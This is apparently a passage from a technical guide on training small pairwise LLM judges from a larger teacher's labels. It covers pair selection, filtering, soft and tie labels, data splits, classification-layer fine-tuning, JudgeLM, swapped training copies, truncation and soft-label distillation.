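The questions should match those the small judge will see in use in language, topic and number of turns. They should also produce answers of varying quality. As *Pair Difficulty Matters* points out, questions that every chatbot answers well, or every chatbot answers badly, produce only close pairs. With a fixed budget, adding questions is usually better than adding pairs per question. Five chatbots make ten pairs per question, but these contain only five different answers.

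The training set should include answers from some chatbots like those the judge will evaluate, because judges trained on older models' answers do worse on newer ones. But if one chatbot wins most of its pairs, the small judge can learn to recognise its style and ignore the content. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by using questions with known solutions and taking both answers in a pair from the same model, one correct and one incorrect. For open-ended questions, an evaluator can sample two answers from one chatbot and have the teacher compare them, though the answers in many of these pairs will be close in quality.

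### How close and how many

How many close pairs the training set needs depends on what the judge is for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* makes the case that close pairs matter little for an overall ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ:

chance that *i* beats *j* = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the estimated strengths fit the data, by |θᵢ − θⱼ|, the difference between the pair's strengths. A wrong verdict therefore has almost no effect on the ranking when the pair is close in strength, but a large effect when the pair is distant. In a simulation, every judge agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but judges that made more of their errors on distant pairs produced worse rankings. Tests of six real judges on two collections of school texts were consistent with this. The correlation between swap consistency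 and ranking accuracy was 0.90 for the most distant quarter of pairs and 0.25 for the closest quarter.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* acknowledges that the argument is weaker when the chatbots are closely matched. A team comparing this week's version of its chatbot with last week's will mostly see close pairs, so its judge needs to be trained on many of them. A judge used to rank a broad range of chatbots needs fewer close pairs, but it still needs some to learn when to call a tie.

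Published training sets vary too much in size to suggest a standard. PandaLM used 300,000 samples, while *FairJudge* (2026) used 16,000, including contrasting examples designed to counter biases unrelated to the answers' meaning. At two calls per pair, labeling 100,000 pairs takes 200,000 calls to the teacher. A team can train the small model on a quarter of its data, then half, then all of it, and stop collecting labels when agreement on held-out pairs no longer rises.

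### The teacher's explanation

Wang, Yu and colleagues also trained a version of PandaLM-7B on the verdicts without the explanations and reference answers. Its accuracy was 47.25%, compared with 59.3% for the version trained with them. Always choosing the second answer would also have scored 47.25%, because it won 472 of the 999 pairs. A failed training run is a more likely explanation than theirs, which was that the extra text helps a model understand the task.

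Training on labels alone can work. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the label people chose most often for each MT-Bench pair, and its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 61.4%.

PandaLM also writes its verdict before its explanation, so explanations can influence its verdicts only through what the model learns from them during training.

The explanations the teacher has already produced are still worth saving because the evaluator may want them later. Each one has to support the final label and match the order of the answers. An explanation that praises "the first answer" becomes wrong when the evaluator swaps the answers to make a second training example.

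### What filtering removes

Many developers still use PandaLM's filter. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model that judges answers about images trains on its own judgments, but only for pairs where it picked the intended winner with the answers shown in both orders.

The filter makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it mostly removes close pairs. The table shows how it would affect the pairs of school texts that teachers compared in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Before filtering, each quarter makes up 25% of the pairs.

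| Teacher | Pairs left | Share from the closest quarter | Share from the most distant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 21% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 19% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 10% | 52% |

The loss is modest with the two stronger teachers, but with Gemma-3-4B more than half of the remaining pairs come from the most distant quarter. A small judge would therefore be trained on few of the cases that will be hardest for it. This makes the filter most harmful with the teachers whose labels most need filtering.

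Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap positions can also strengthen other biases. If a teacher is biased toward long answers, its verdict on a close pair is more likely to stay the same after the swap when one answer is much longer than the other. The close pairs that remain will then include too many whose verdicts were based on length.

Requiring a clear majority among repeated calls also removes many pairs. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), Qwen3-235B compared the reasoning in 600 pairs of mathematics solutions, with eight votes per pair. On 166 pairs, no verdict received five votes. The majority requirement did not remove position bias, since the second answer won 151 of the 247 pairs that had a clear winner.

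### Keeping the close pairs

An evaluator can keep close pairs by labelling them as ties, giving them soft labels or weighting them less in training. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that some disagreement between human labellers is informative and some is noise. The same applies to disagreement among a teacher's votes. The evaluator should still drop pairs that the teacher decided only by the order of the responses.

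*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compares several kinds of label. Suppose the teacher gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B. The evaluator can record 0.8 directly, record 1 (A wins) with probability 0.8 and 0 (B wins) otherwise, or record 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (a tie) otherwise. All three labels average 0.8, so with unlimited data a model would learn the same thing from each. With limited data, the labels' variance matters too. It is 0 for the first kind, 0.16 for the second and 0.06 for the third.

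The researchers tested this by training two small reward models on labels from a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs came from a different source than the training data.

| Label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
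| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a tie label gave most of the benefit of exact probabilities. But on pairs like those in the training data, the best and worst label types differed by only about half a point or less. The win-or-loss labels were also random draws, so they were as noisy as single calls to a judge. Majority votes would probably have done better.

In a second test, ties made up as much as 75% of a fixed number of training pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than two points, so tied pairs are still useful for training. But the test measured only whether the models picked the right winner, not whether they would recognise a tie.

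Ties also need a training method that can represent them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding tied pairs to the standard method, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, made the model worse at translation and summarisation. This did not happen with versions that give ties their own probability. A small judge with three possible verdicts can already represent ties, but it will also learn how often its teacher declares them. When Cai and colleagues ran 21 judges on PandaLM's pairs, the judges' tie rates ranged from 0.4% to 24.7%.

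Soft labels are useful only if they contain more information than a single winner. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the shares of human votes and measured the distance between its predicted shares and the real ones (0 is a perfect match). On MNLI, with five people's labels per item, training on vote shares cut the distance from 0.742 to 0.271. It fell only from 0.833 to 0.831 on MT-Bench, which has little more than one vote per comparison, so most soft labels there come from one or two people. When the researchers also shifted the vote shares slightly during training, in whichever direction made them hardest for the model to match, the distance on MT-Bench fell to 0.675. For a teacher without reliable probabilities, soft labels therefore require several votes per pair.

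Giving doubtful pairs less weight means multiplying each pair's contribution to the training error by a number between 0 and 1. A pair with a 6–0 vote might get a weight of 1 and a pair with a 4–2 vote a weight of 1/3. The label on the second pair is still "A wins", so training still pushes the small judge towards certainty, though less strongly, whereas a soft label would teach it to be uncertain. Weights are most useful when each example includes a written explanation, because an explanation can support only one verdict.

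Soft labels are still the best choice if the evaluator can get good ones. If not, the evaluator can train two small judges, one with the conflicting pairs and one without them, and compare them on human-labelled pairs, including close ones.

### Writing pairs that differ in one respect

An evaluator can also create pairs by editing existing answers. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, did this for judges that look at a single answer and decide whether it meets a criterion, such as being free of invented facts. Their method has four steps:

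1. Take an answer with a known label.
2. Have DeepSeek-V3.2 write another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label.
3. Have DeepSeek-R1 compare the two answers in both orders. Keep the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. Otherwise try again, up to a limit.
4. Train the small judge on the original single answers and on the new pairs in both orders.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of six criteria, with 746 to 1,284 pairwise examples per criterion. They then tested it on single answers and measured its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Its average F1 was 74.5 before training, 87.9 after training on single answers, and 90.4 after training on both single answers and pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best commercial model they tested without further training, scored 78.6.

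Adding the pairs helped on all six criteria, though the gain on one was within the normal variation between runs. It also nearly doubled the number of training examples, and the study did not test whether the same number of ordinary examples would have helped as much. Each condition had only one training run.

The study tested only single answers, so it does not show that the method improves pairwise judges. Training on pairs alone raised the average score to just 75.9, so learning to compare answers did little to help the model judge them one at a time. Learning to judge single answers may also do little to help a model compare them, in which case a pairwise judge should train mostly on pairs.

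The method for building the pairs does carry over. In the bread example, an evaluator could take the correct answer and change only the cause, from starch recrystallising to moisture escaping. The two answers would have the same length, style and advice, so the small judge could pick the winner only by checking the explanation. An independent model should check each pair in both orders.

The edits should fix wrong answers as well as add errors to correct ones. If every edited answer were the worse one, the small judge could learn to recognise the editing model's style. Zangooei and colleagues avoided this by starting with equal numbers of answers that met each criterion and answers that did not.

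It is hard to edit an answer so that only one thing changes. In one accepted pair, one answer gives advice on pickpocketing, and the other refuses and offers tips on protecting belongings. The two also differ in tone and purpose. Edited pairs have a clear winner by design, so they can teach a judge to notice a small but decisive error. Teaching it to choose between two good answers with different strengths still requires real pairs.

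### Splitting the data

The evaluator has to set aside test data before training begins. Splitting the pairs at random does not work, because different pairs share the same questions and answers.

Suppose chatbots W, X, Y and Z all answer the same question about bread, which makes six pairs. The training set includes two of these pairs, in which W beats X and X beats Y, and the test set includes W against Y. A small judge that has memorized which bread answers won can choose W without comparing it with Y. If 80% of all pairs go into training at random, both answers will have appeared in training for 92% of the test pairs.

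Reusing training questions in the test set can inflate a judge's score, even when the answers are new. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to both training questions and new questions, and nearly all did worse on the new questions. This may be partly because the questions had fixed solutions that a judge could memorise, so the effect could be smaller for open-ended chat.

Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge a leak of this kind in one of their six tests. Each question in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, came with a correct and an incorrect answer. The researchers assigned each answer to training or testing separately, so the same question could appear in both. With this test excluded, adding pairs still improves the average score by 2.4 points.

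The test also needs new chatbots. PandaLM's test had new questions but the same five chatbots as the training set. A judge that always chose the chatbot people preferred more often in each pairing, without reading the answers, would match 587 of the 999 human labels. PandaLM-7B matched 592, so the test cannot rule out that it had learned to recognise the chatbots.

To avoid both problems, the evaluator holds out whole questions and whole chatbots. If ten chatbots each answer 1,000 questions, there are 45 pairings and 45,000 possible pairs. Holding out 200 questions and two chatbots divides them like this:

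| | 800 training questions | 200 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both chatbots in training | 22,400 pairs for training | 5,600 pairs to test new questions |
| At least one held-out chatbot | 13,600 pairs to test new chatbots | 3,400 pairs to test both |

Labeling a few hundred test pairs from each group is enough to show whether new questions or new chatbots are harder for the small model. At least one held-out chatbot should come from a model family absent from training, because models from the same family often write alike. Reworded questions, swapped copies and edited answers have to stay on the same side of the split as their originals. The evaluator also needs a separate set of questions for choosing the training settings, since choosing them on the test set would inflate the final score.

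A team can skip holding out questions only if it always evaluates its chatbots on the same ones, such as a fixed set of 500. It can then include those questions in training and test the small judge on new chatbots' answers to them. The result will apply only to those 500 questions.

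## Fine-tuning a small model to give the verdict

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained language model's training on examples of one task, in this case pairs of responses labeled by the teacher. The evaluator first chooses the format of the small judge's verdict, which determines whether the judge can give probabilities, how it expresses a tie and how long each call takes.

### Three forms of output

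For the bread question, the small judge could return any of these:

| Form | Output | How a program finds the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Classification layer | A 60%, B 30%, tie 10% | Takes the largest probability |
| Generated word | "A" | Reads the word |
| Two generated scores | "8 6" | Compares the scores and records a tie if they are equal |

A language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next token. A classification layer replaces that last step. It multiplies the list by three sets of weights to get one number, called a logit, for each outcome. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

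probability of an outcome = e^(its logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over all three outcomes)

Logits of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 give the 60%, 30% and 10% in the table. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the new layer has only 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. The judge needs one pass through the model, and its output can always be read as a verdict, but it cannot produce an explanation.

If the model writes its verdict as text, as it normally answers, it can also add an explanation. But small models often don't follow the required format. When Zheng and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as a judge without training it to judge, their program couldn't read between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs, depending on the prompt. For example, the model would write "Answer A is better than answer B" where the program expected a letter in brackets.

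A program can avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B" and "C" (for a tie) and rescaling them to add up to 1. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) uses this method with Phi-4 as the judge and no further training. Phi-4 chose "C" in only 0.3% of calls, yet 22.8% of the pairs ended as ties because its verdicts conflicted when the two answers were swapped. Even with this method, the model still has to learn from labels when to call a tie.

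Giving each answer a score shows how far apart the two are, but scores suit the training method less well. The model learns a score as a word, so when the correct score is 8, the training program treats a 7 as no closer than a 1.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls judges that write text "generative" and judges trained as classifiers "discriminative", though it uses "discriminative" for models that score a single answer. These single-answer models cannot represent a tie directly, because two scores are almost never exactly equal. If the small judge only has to give verdicts, a classification layer is the simplest choice, and it can learn from soft labels without changes.

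### The loss for a hard label and a soft label

The training program compares each output with the label, calculates a number called the loss, and adjusts the model's weights to make the loss smaller. For a choice among three outcomes, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ *q* ln *p*, summed over "A wins", "B wins" and "tie"

Here *q* is the label's probability for an outcome and *p* is the small judge's. A hard label has *q* = 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, so the loss is −ln *p* for that outcome.

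Suppose the teacher judged a pair six times, with four votes for A and two for B. The hard label is "A wins", and the soft label is 67% for A, 33% for B and 0% for a tie. The table shows the loss for three possible outputs:

| Small judge's output (A, B, tie) | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.11 | 1.07 |

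The hard-label loss keeps falling as the judge becomes more certain of A, while the soft-label loss is lowest when the output matches the vote shares. Of the three outputs, the confident one in the last row has the highest soft-label loss.

The two labels also push the judge in different directions. Training pushes each logit in proportion to *q* − *p*. If the judge gives 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to a tie, the hard label pushes A up by 0.40, B down by 0.30 and the tie down by 0.10. The soft label pushes A up by 0.07, B up by 0.03 and the tie down by 0.10.

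Many descriptions of soft-label training mention Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which is the cross-entropy minus the label's entropy (0.64 for the 4–2 vote). The label's entropy does not depend on the small judge, so both losses lead to the same training.

When the judge generates text, the loss is the average cross-entropy over all the tokens. If the output is one verdict token followed by a 150-token explanation, the verdict accounts for less than 1% of the loss. An evaluator who cares mainly about the verdict can give that token more weight or leave out the explanation. To use a soft label, the evaluator applies the formula above only to the verdict token.

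### Vicuna-13B with a classification layer

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B as a three-way classifier, largely to eliminate its unreadable outputs. They sampled 22,000 single-turn votes from Chatbot Arena, covering about 15 chatbots. They trained the model on 20,000 of the votes for three passes and used the other 2,000 to choose the settings.

They then repeated their test with 80 pairs of similar answers. The trained model's swap consistency was 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's, and every output was readable. Before training, the model had reached 16.2% with the best of three prompts. With the prompt used after training, it had reached 15.0%, and 22.5% of its outputs were unreadable. The classification format alone could therefore explain at most 22.5 points of the 50-point rise from 15.0%, and the rest must come from what the model learned.

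The trained judge agreed with 56.8% of human votes from MT-Bench when ties were included and 85.5% when they were excluded. GPT-4 reached 66% with ties and about the same as the trained judge without them, which suggests that the trained judge's main weakness was deciding when two answers were equally good. This may be partly because the tie label in its training data also covered "both are bad" votes.

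The result shows that three-way classification is a workable way to train a judge, but because the labels were people's votes, it doesn't show that a small model can imitate a larger one.

### JudgeLM

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained models to imitate GPT-4's judgments. They took 105,000 questions from four public collections, had 11 open chatbots answer them, and drew two answers at random for each question. GPT-4 scored both answers and wrote an explanation, once without a reference answer and once with one. The researchers set aside 5,000 questions for validation and trained on the other 100,000. The judgments cost about $4,000, or roughly 4 cents per question.

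The small judges were Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They wrote two scores and then an explanation. Without training as a judge, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the validation questions, whereas the trained judges always produced one.

The table shows agreement with GPT-4 (with ties), followed by swap consistency:

| Training pairs | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
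| 3,500 | 75.87% / 73.45% | 80.61% / 78.91% | 85.38% / 85.16% |
| 10,000 | 78.89% / 78.25% | 83.19% / 81.90% | 87.49% / 86.40% |
| 30,000 | 81.43% / 80.89% | 84.39% / 82.99% | 88.84% / 87.34% |
| 100,000 | 83.71% / 82.62% | 85.87% / 83.01% | 90.06% / 87.93% |

The 33B model trained on 3,500 pairs agreed with GPT-4 more often than the 7B model trained on 100,000. At 4 cents per label, 3,500 labels cost about $140 and 100,000 cost about $4,000. A larger model can therefore save most of the labelling budget, though it costs more to run on every pair it judges.

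The researchers compare the 90% figure with the highest agreement among people on MT-Bench, which was 82%. The comparison means little because the two figures come from different pairs and labels. The validation pairs came from the same collections and the same 11 chatbots as the training pairs, so they do not test the judge on new chatbots.

#### Reference answers

A small model may not know enough to tell which answer is right. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained some judges with a reference answer in the prompt. They also tried "reference drop", which randomly removes the reference from some training examples. These results are for the 7B model with 3,500 training pairs:

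| References in training | Reference in the test | Agreement with ties | Swap consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.87% | 73.45% |
| No | Yes | 73.09% | 67.75% |
| Yes | Yes | 80.15% | 81.23% |
| Yes | No | 75.69% | 73.40% |
| Some examples | No | 76.86% | 77.13% |
| Some examples | Yes | 80.35% | 81.24% |

A reference answer helped only if the judge had been trained with references. Otherwise it made the judge worse, and the share of pairs on which swapping the answers revealed a bias towards the first one rose from 19.83% to 29.44%. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references worked whether or not the judge was given a reference. GPT-4 had changed most of its judgments after seeing the reference, so the gain may partly reflect labels that were easier to learn.

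The final JudgeLM models combined reference drop with swapped copies of the training pairs. Their swap consistency without references was 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than that of the plain models trained on 100,000 pairs, but their agreement with GPT-4 was 1.0 to 2.6 points lower. The cause of the lower agreement is unclear, because each addition on its own had raised agreement slightly in the small tests. The final 33B model's agreement was 89.03%, so the 90% figure is for the plain version.

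#### Scores before or after the explanation

Writing the explanation first lets a judge compare the answers before scoring them. In a test with the 7B model and 3,500 pairs, this order barely changed agreement, which was 75.54%, compared with 75.87% when the scores came first. Swap consistency rose from 73.45% to 74.39%.

Putting the explanation before the scores spread the errors more evenly between the two positions but barely reduced their number. With scores first, swapping the answers revealed a bias towards the first answer on 19.83% of pairs and towards the second on 6.72%. With the explanation first, the figures were 15.05% and 10.56%. These judges had only learned to copy GPT-4's explanations, and training a judge with rewards for correct verdicts may give different results.

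Zhu and colleagues kept the scores before the explanation so that the judge can stop once it has given them. On one A100 graphics processor, the 7B model took 6 hours and 40 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs with explanations and 24 minutes without. On eight processors, without explanations, the 7B model took 3 minutes and the 33B model took 15.

#### Results on human labels

The JudgeLM models matched the human label on 65.07% (7B), 68.97% (13B) and 75.18% (33B) of PandaLM's 999 test pairs, with ties included. GPT-4, their teacher, scored 66.47%, almost nine points below the 33B model. About half of the test questions came from categories missing from JudgeLM's own data, such as business and summarising.

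The 33B model was also more consistent than its teacher, GPT-4. It gave the same result in both orders on 91.36% of the validation pairs, compared with 85.82% for GPT-4. These results show that a student model can outperform its teacher, although high agreement with a teacher does not make a judge accurate.

The JudgeLM data is for academic research only, because OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models. An evaluator should check the teacher model's terms of use before paying for its labels.

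### Swapped training copies

For each training pair, the evaluator can add a copy with the answers in the opposite order, without calling the teacher again. A hard label of "first answer better" becomes "second answer better", a soft label of 67% and 33% becomes 33% and 67%, and a tie stays the same. If the example includes scores or an explanation, the scores and the explanation's references to the two answers have to be swapped too.

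To see why this helps, take the model of position bias from earlier, in which the judge chooses the first answer with probability σ(*d* + *b*). If the label is "A wins", the two copies together have the loss

−ln σ(*d* + *b*) − ln σ(*d* − *b*)

where *d* is A's lead and *b* is the offset for coming first. For any given lead, this sum is smallest when *b* is zero. With *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 1, the loss is 0.22 for one order and 1.04 for the other, or 1.26 in total. With *b* = 0 it is 0.51 for each, or 1.03.

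Without the swapped copies, a position bias can reduce the loss. If 60% of the labels favour the first answer, a judge that cannot tell two answers apart gets a lower loss by leaning towards the first. The copies remove this advantage by making the two positions win equally often.

In Zhu and colleagues' test with the 7B model and 3,500 pairs, adding swapped copies raised swap consistency from 73.45% to 78.89%. Collecting 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 3,500 raised it almost as much, to 78.25%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.87% to only 76.51% with the swapped copies, but to 78.89% with the extra labelled pairs. Swapped copies are therefore worth adding to every training set, but they do not replace more labelled pairs.

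The verdict still changed with the order of the answers on 21% of pairs, and the bias remained stronger towards the first answer (15.34%) than towards the second (5.77%). GPT-4's own bias on these pairs was slightly towards the second answer, so the small judge probably did not learn its preference for the first from GPT-4. Vicuna-13B already strongly favoured the first answer before it was trained as a judge.

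The copies cannot guarantee symmetry because they only reduce the loss on the training pairs. A judge can treat both orders alike on those pairs and still have an offset on a new pair, especially a close one. Most small judges also process text from left to right, so they process the first answer without access to the second. Swapping the answers changes the calculation at every step, and nothing in the model forces the two results to match.

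### Averaging both orders at run time

The evaluator can guarantee symmetry by running the trained judge in both orders and averaging its probabilities, just as one can with a teacher's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives A, B and a tie 60%, 30% and 10% when A comes first, and 40%, 45% and 15% when B comes first. The averages are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Swapping the responses changes only the order in which the numbers are averaged, so the result stays the same. This holds for every pair, including kinds of text the judge never saw in training.

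A symmetric judge can still be inaccurate. Daoyuan Li (2024), in *pairjudge*, a software library for training pairwise judges, describes a test with the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. After training on 16,000 pairs with Arena votes, the model changed its verdict on 29.2% of 2,000 new pairs when the answers swapped places. Averaging its predictions over both orders removed this inconsistency, but accuracy with ties included was 45.6% before and 45.1% after. The average loss fell only from 1.050 to 1.046, compared with 1.099 for a judge that gives each outcome a probability of one third.

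Averaging over both answer orders helped a larger model more. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Kev-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model that chooses among fixed options and returns a probability for each. Compared with a single call, averaging raised its accuracy by 5.5 points on JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, and by 1.8 to 2.2 points on three other collections. Averaging over three wordings of the question as well, for six calls in total, brought no consistent further gain.

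With a small judge, the second call, with the answers swapped, takes little compute. An evaluator should measure swap consistency on the single calls, before averaging, because averaging makes it 100% even for a judge that always prefers the first answer.

### When a pair is too long

Every model has a limit on the length of its input, and the evaluator often sets a lower one to save memory. JudgeLM's limit was 2,048 tokens. If the instructions take 150 tokens, the question 100 and each answer 1,200, the total is 2,650, which is 602 too many. A program that cuts off the end removes about half of the second answer, along with the request for a verdict if that comes last.

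Truncating the end of the input undermines training on swapped copies of each pair. One copy is missing the end of answer B and the other is missing the end of answer A, yet both have a label based on the complete answers. The judge can then learn that the second answer is usually the unfinished one. Averaging the results from both orders at run time makes the damage symmetrical, but neither call includes both complete answers.

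*pairjudge* instead shortens the question and both answers. By default, the question gets 20% of the available space and each answer gets 40%, with an ellipsis marking every cut. In the example, about 760 tokens of each answer would remain. In longer conversations, it keeps as many complete turns as will fit and shortens the next one. If fewer than 80 tokens are left for a turn, it drops that turn and all later ones.

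Truncating both answers treats them alike, but it can still remove the part that decides the verdict. A program may fail in its last line, and a user may have voted because of the final turn. The evaluator should count how many pairs exceed the length limit before training. If only a few do, leaving them out of the training set and sending similar pairs to the teacher when the judge is in use is safer. If many do, the small judge needs a higher limit.

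### Distilling the probabilities of a large model

A contest in 2024 produced a well-known example of soft-label distillation. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, worked with the contest site Kaggle to offer $100,000 in prizes for predicting how Arena users would vote. It released more than 55,000 conversations with votes for training and kept another set hidden for testing. According to *pairjudge*, which grew out of the fourth-place entry, 1,849 teams took part.

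According to *LoRA-LiteE* (2024), each entry had to give probabilities for A, B and a tie that added up to 1. The contest score was the average hard-label loss from the formula above, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. When the two answers were identical, the fourth-placed entry therefore gave a tie a probability of only 88% and each answer 6%, in case the user had picked one anyway.

Golubev, in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, an account by another contestant, describes how the winning team trained its model:

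1. Fine-tune a large model, such as Llama 3 70B or Qwen2 72B, on the human votes. Do this in five folds, which means dividing the data into five parts and training five versions, each with a different part left out.
2. Have the large models predict the three probabilities for the conversations.
3. For each fold, train Gemma 2 9B on those probabilities with the KL loss, which gives five small judges.
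4. Average the five small judges' added weights to get a single model.

The fourth step works because the team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights. LoRA can learn a change to that layer as the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together have about 131,000 weights. All five judges shared the same original Gemma, so the team could average only the additions. The resulting model takes as much compute to run as one 9-billion-parameter model and is about an eighth of the size of its teachers.

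Probabilities help here because each conversation had only one vote. If 60% of users would prefer answer A, the recorded vote will favour B 40% of the time. A large model that has learned from many similar conversations can estimate a probability closer to 60%, and the small judge can learn from that instead of the noisy vote. The probabilities are most useful on conversations that the large model did not train on, because it may have memorised the votes in its training data and become overconfident about them.

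The winning team's teacher was a trained judge. An evaluator whose teacher is a hosted model may not be able to train it or see its probabilities. In that case, the evaluator will have to call the teacher repeatedly, with the two responses in both orders, and use the vote shares.

The fourth-placed entry used soft labels to add training data. A Gemma 2 9B judge first trained on 88,000 conversations with human votes. It then predicted probabilities for 30,000 conversations without votes, and a new copy of Gemma trained on both sets. Both models were the same size, so the method did not produce a smaller judge. *pairjudge* can average such predictions over both orders of the responses, which keeps the first judge's position bias out of the new labels.

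The contest rankings show that a 9-billion-parameter judge trained this way can beat well over a thousand other entries at predicting people's votes. It is unclear how much distillation contributed, because each entry combines many decisions.

### How small the judge can be

The smallest judges in current use are often encoders. An encoder, such as BERT, reads the whole text at once and returns a label, but can't generate text. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), an encoder matched or beat general-purpose judges up to 70 times its size, including Qwen 3 14B, which implies that the encoder had about 200 million parameters. It also beat a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model three times its size. But its task was easier than pairwise judging, because it only had to decide whether one answer agreed with a reference answer.

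*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used encoders to decide whether chatbots' answers were unsafe. On new data, a fine-tuned encoder did better than several much larger safety judges but worse than the best ones. The paper recommends using encoders as a first filter and sending the harder cases to a larger model. Both studies concern single answers. Choosing between two good answers to an open question requires finer distinctions, so an evaluator should test an encoder on real pairs before relying on it.

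The evidence on pairs comes mainly from small models that process text from left to right. Subramanian compared several of them with larger judges. The MT-Bench column uses 313 human votes, excluding ties, and the JudgeBench column uses 350 pairs in which only one answer is correct. Except where noted, the figures are averages over both answer orders.

| Judge | Parameters | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
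|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 80.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, verdict only | 4 billion | 81.5% | 65.6% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 4.5 billion | 83.4% | 70.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | Not published | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6, verdict only | Not published | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first (one order) | 4 billion | Not tested | 84.0% |

On MT-Bench, the gaps between the judges are too small to rank them with 313 votes. On JudgeBench, the small judges that answered immediately were 14 to 19 points behind GPT-5.6. Kev-4B's training data contained no human preferences, so a judge of the same size trained on a teacher's labels might do better.

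Models below 1 billion parameters look much weaker. Kev-0.8B was close to guessing, and the half-billion-parameter judge from *pairjudge* was only slightly better. That judge trained for just 25 minutes, though, so a model of its size might do better with more training. Increasing Kev from 4 to 9 billion parameters added no more than 3 points. It also didn't make the model more consistent on JudgeBench, where both sizes changed their verdicts on 38% to 39% of pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped.

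*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide with an earlier version of Jev, a commercial model that also returns probabilities without generating text. That version was within three points of GPT-6 on tasks it could judge from the text alone, such as ordinary preferences between chat answers. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the right answer first.

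Giving Kev-4B reference answers written by GPT-5.6 raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 66.6% to 88.0%. But on questions that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, it was right only 28% of the time with a reference, compared with 50% when it checked each answer against a list of criteria. Many different answers can satisfy an instruction, so an answer that differs from the reference can still be right.

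Alternatively, the small judge can work out the answer itself. Qwen3.5-4B gained more than 18 points on JudgeBench when it reasoned before giving its verdict, matching GPT-5.6 answering immediately. It took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

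## Training a small judge to reason before it decides

Reasoning before the verdict helped Qwen3.5-4B far more than it helped JudgeLM's 7B model. The two tests differ in many ways, including that JudgeLM learned to explain its verdicts by copying GPT-4. Newer methods instead train a small judge on text it writes itself. They score that text by whether it leads to the right verdict, or by how likely a stronger model would have been to write it.

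### Why copying the teacher's text can fail

When a small judge learns to continue a teacher's explanation, every token counts equally in the loss. In the bread example, only a few words of a 150-token explanation state the decisive fact, that recrystallising starch makes bread stale. A small judge can reduce its loss considerably by learning the usual ways to open an explanation, praise each answer and conclude, but it may still write a fluent explanation that names the wrong cause.

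The judge also never trains on its own mistakes. In use, it continues its own text, so if it writes early on that dry air is the main cause, the rest of the explanation builds on an error that the teacher's text never contained. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a reason to train judges on their own text.

Copying a larger model's reasoning can still be a useful first stage. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B judges with and without reasoning on labels from GPT-OSS-120B. The reasoning judges did better, but only when trained on the larger model's reasoning as well as its labels.

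### Keeping the judgments that reach the right label

The simplest alternative is rejection sampling:

1. The small judge writes several judgments of each pair, with the temperature above 0.
2. A program discards those whose verdict differs from the label.
3. It keeps one of the remaining judgments at random, or drops the pair if none is left.
4. The judge trains on the kept judgments with the usual supervised loss, and the cycle starts again with the improved judge.

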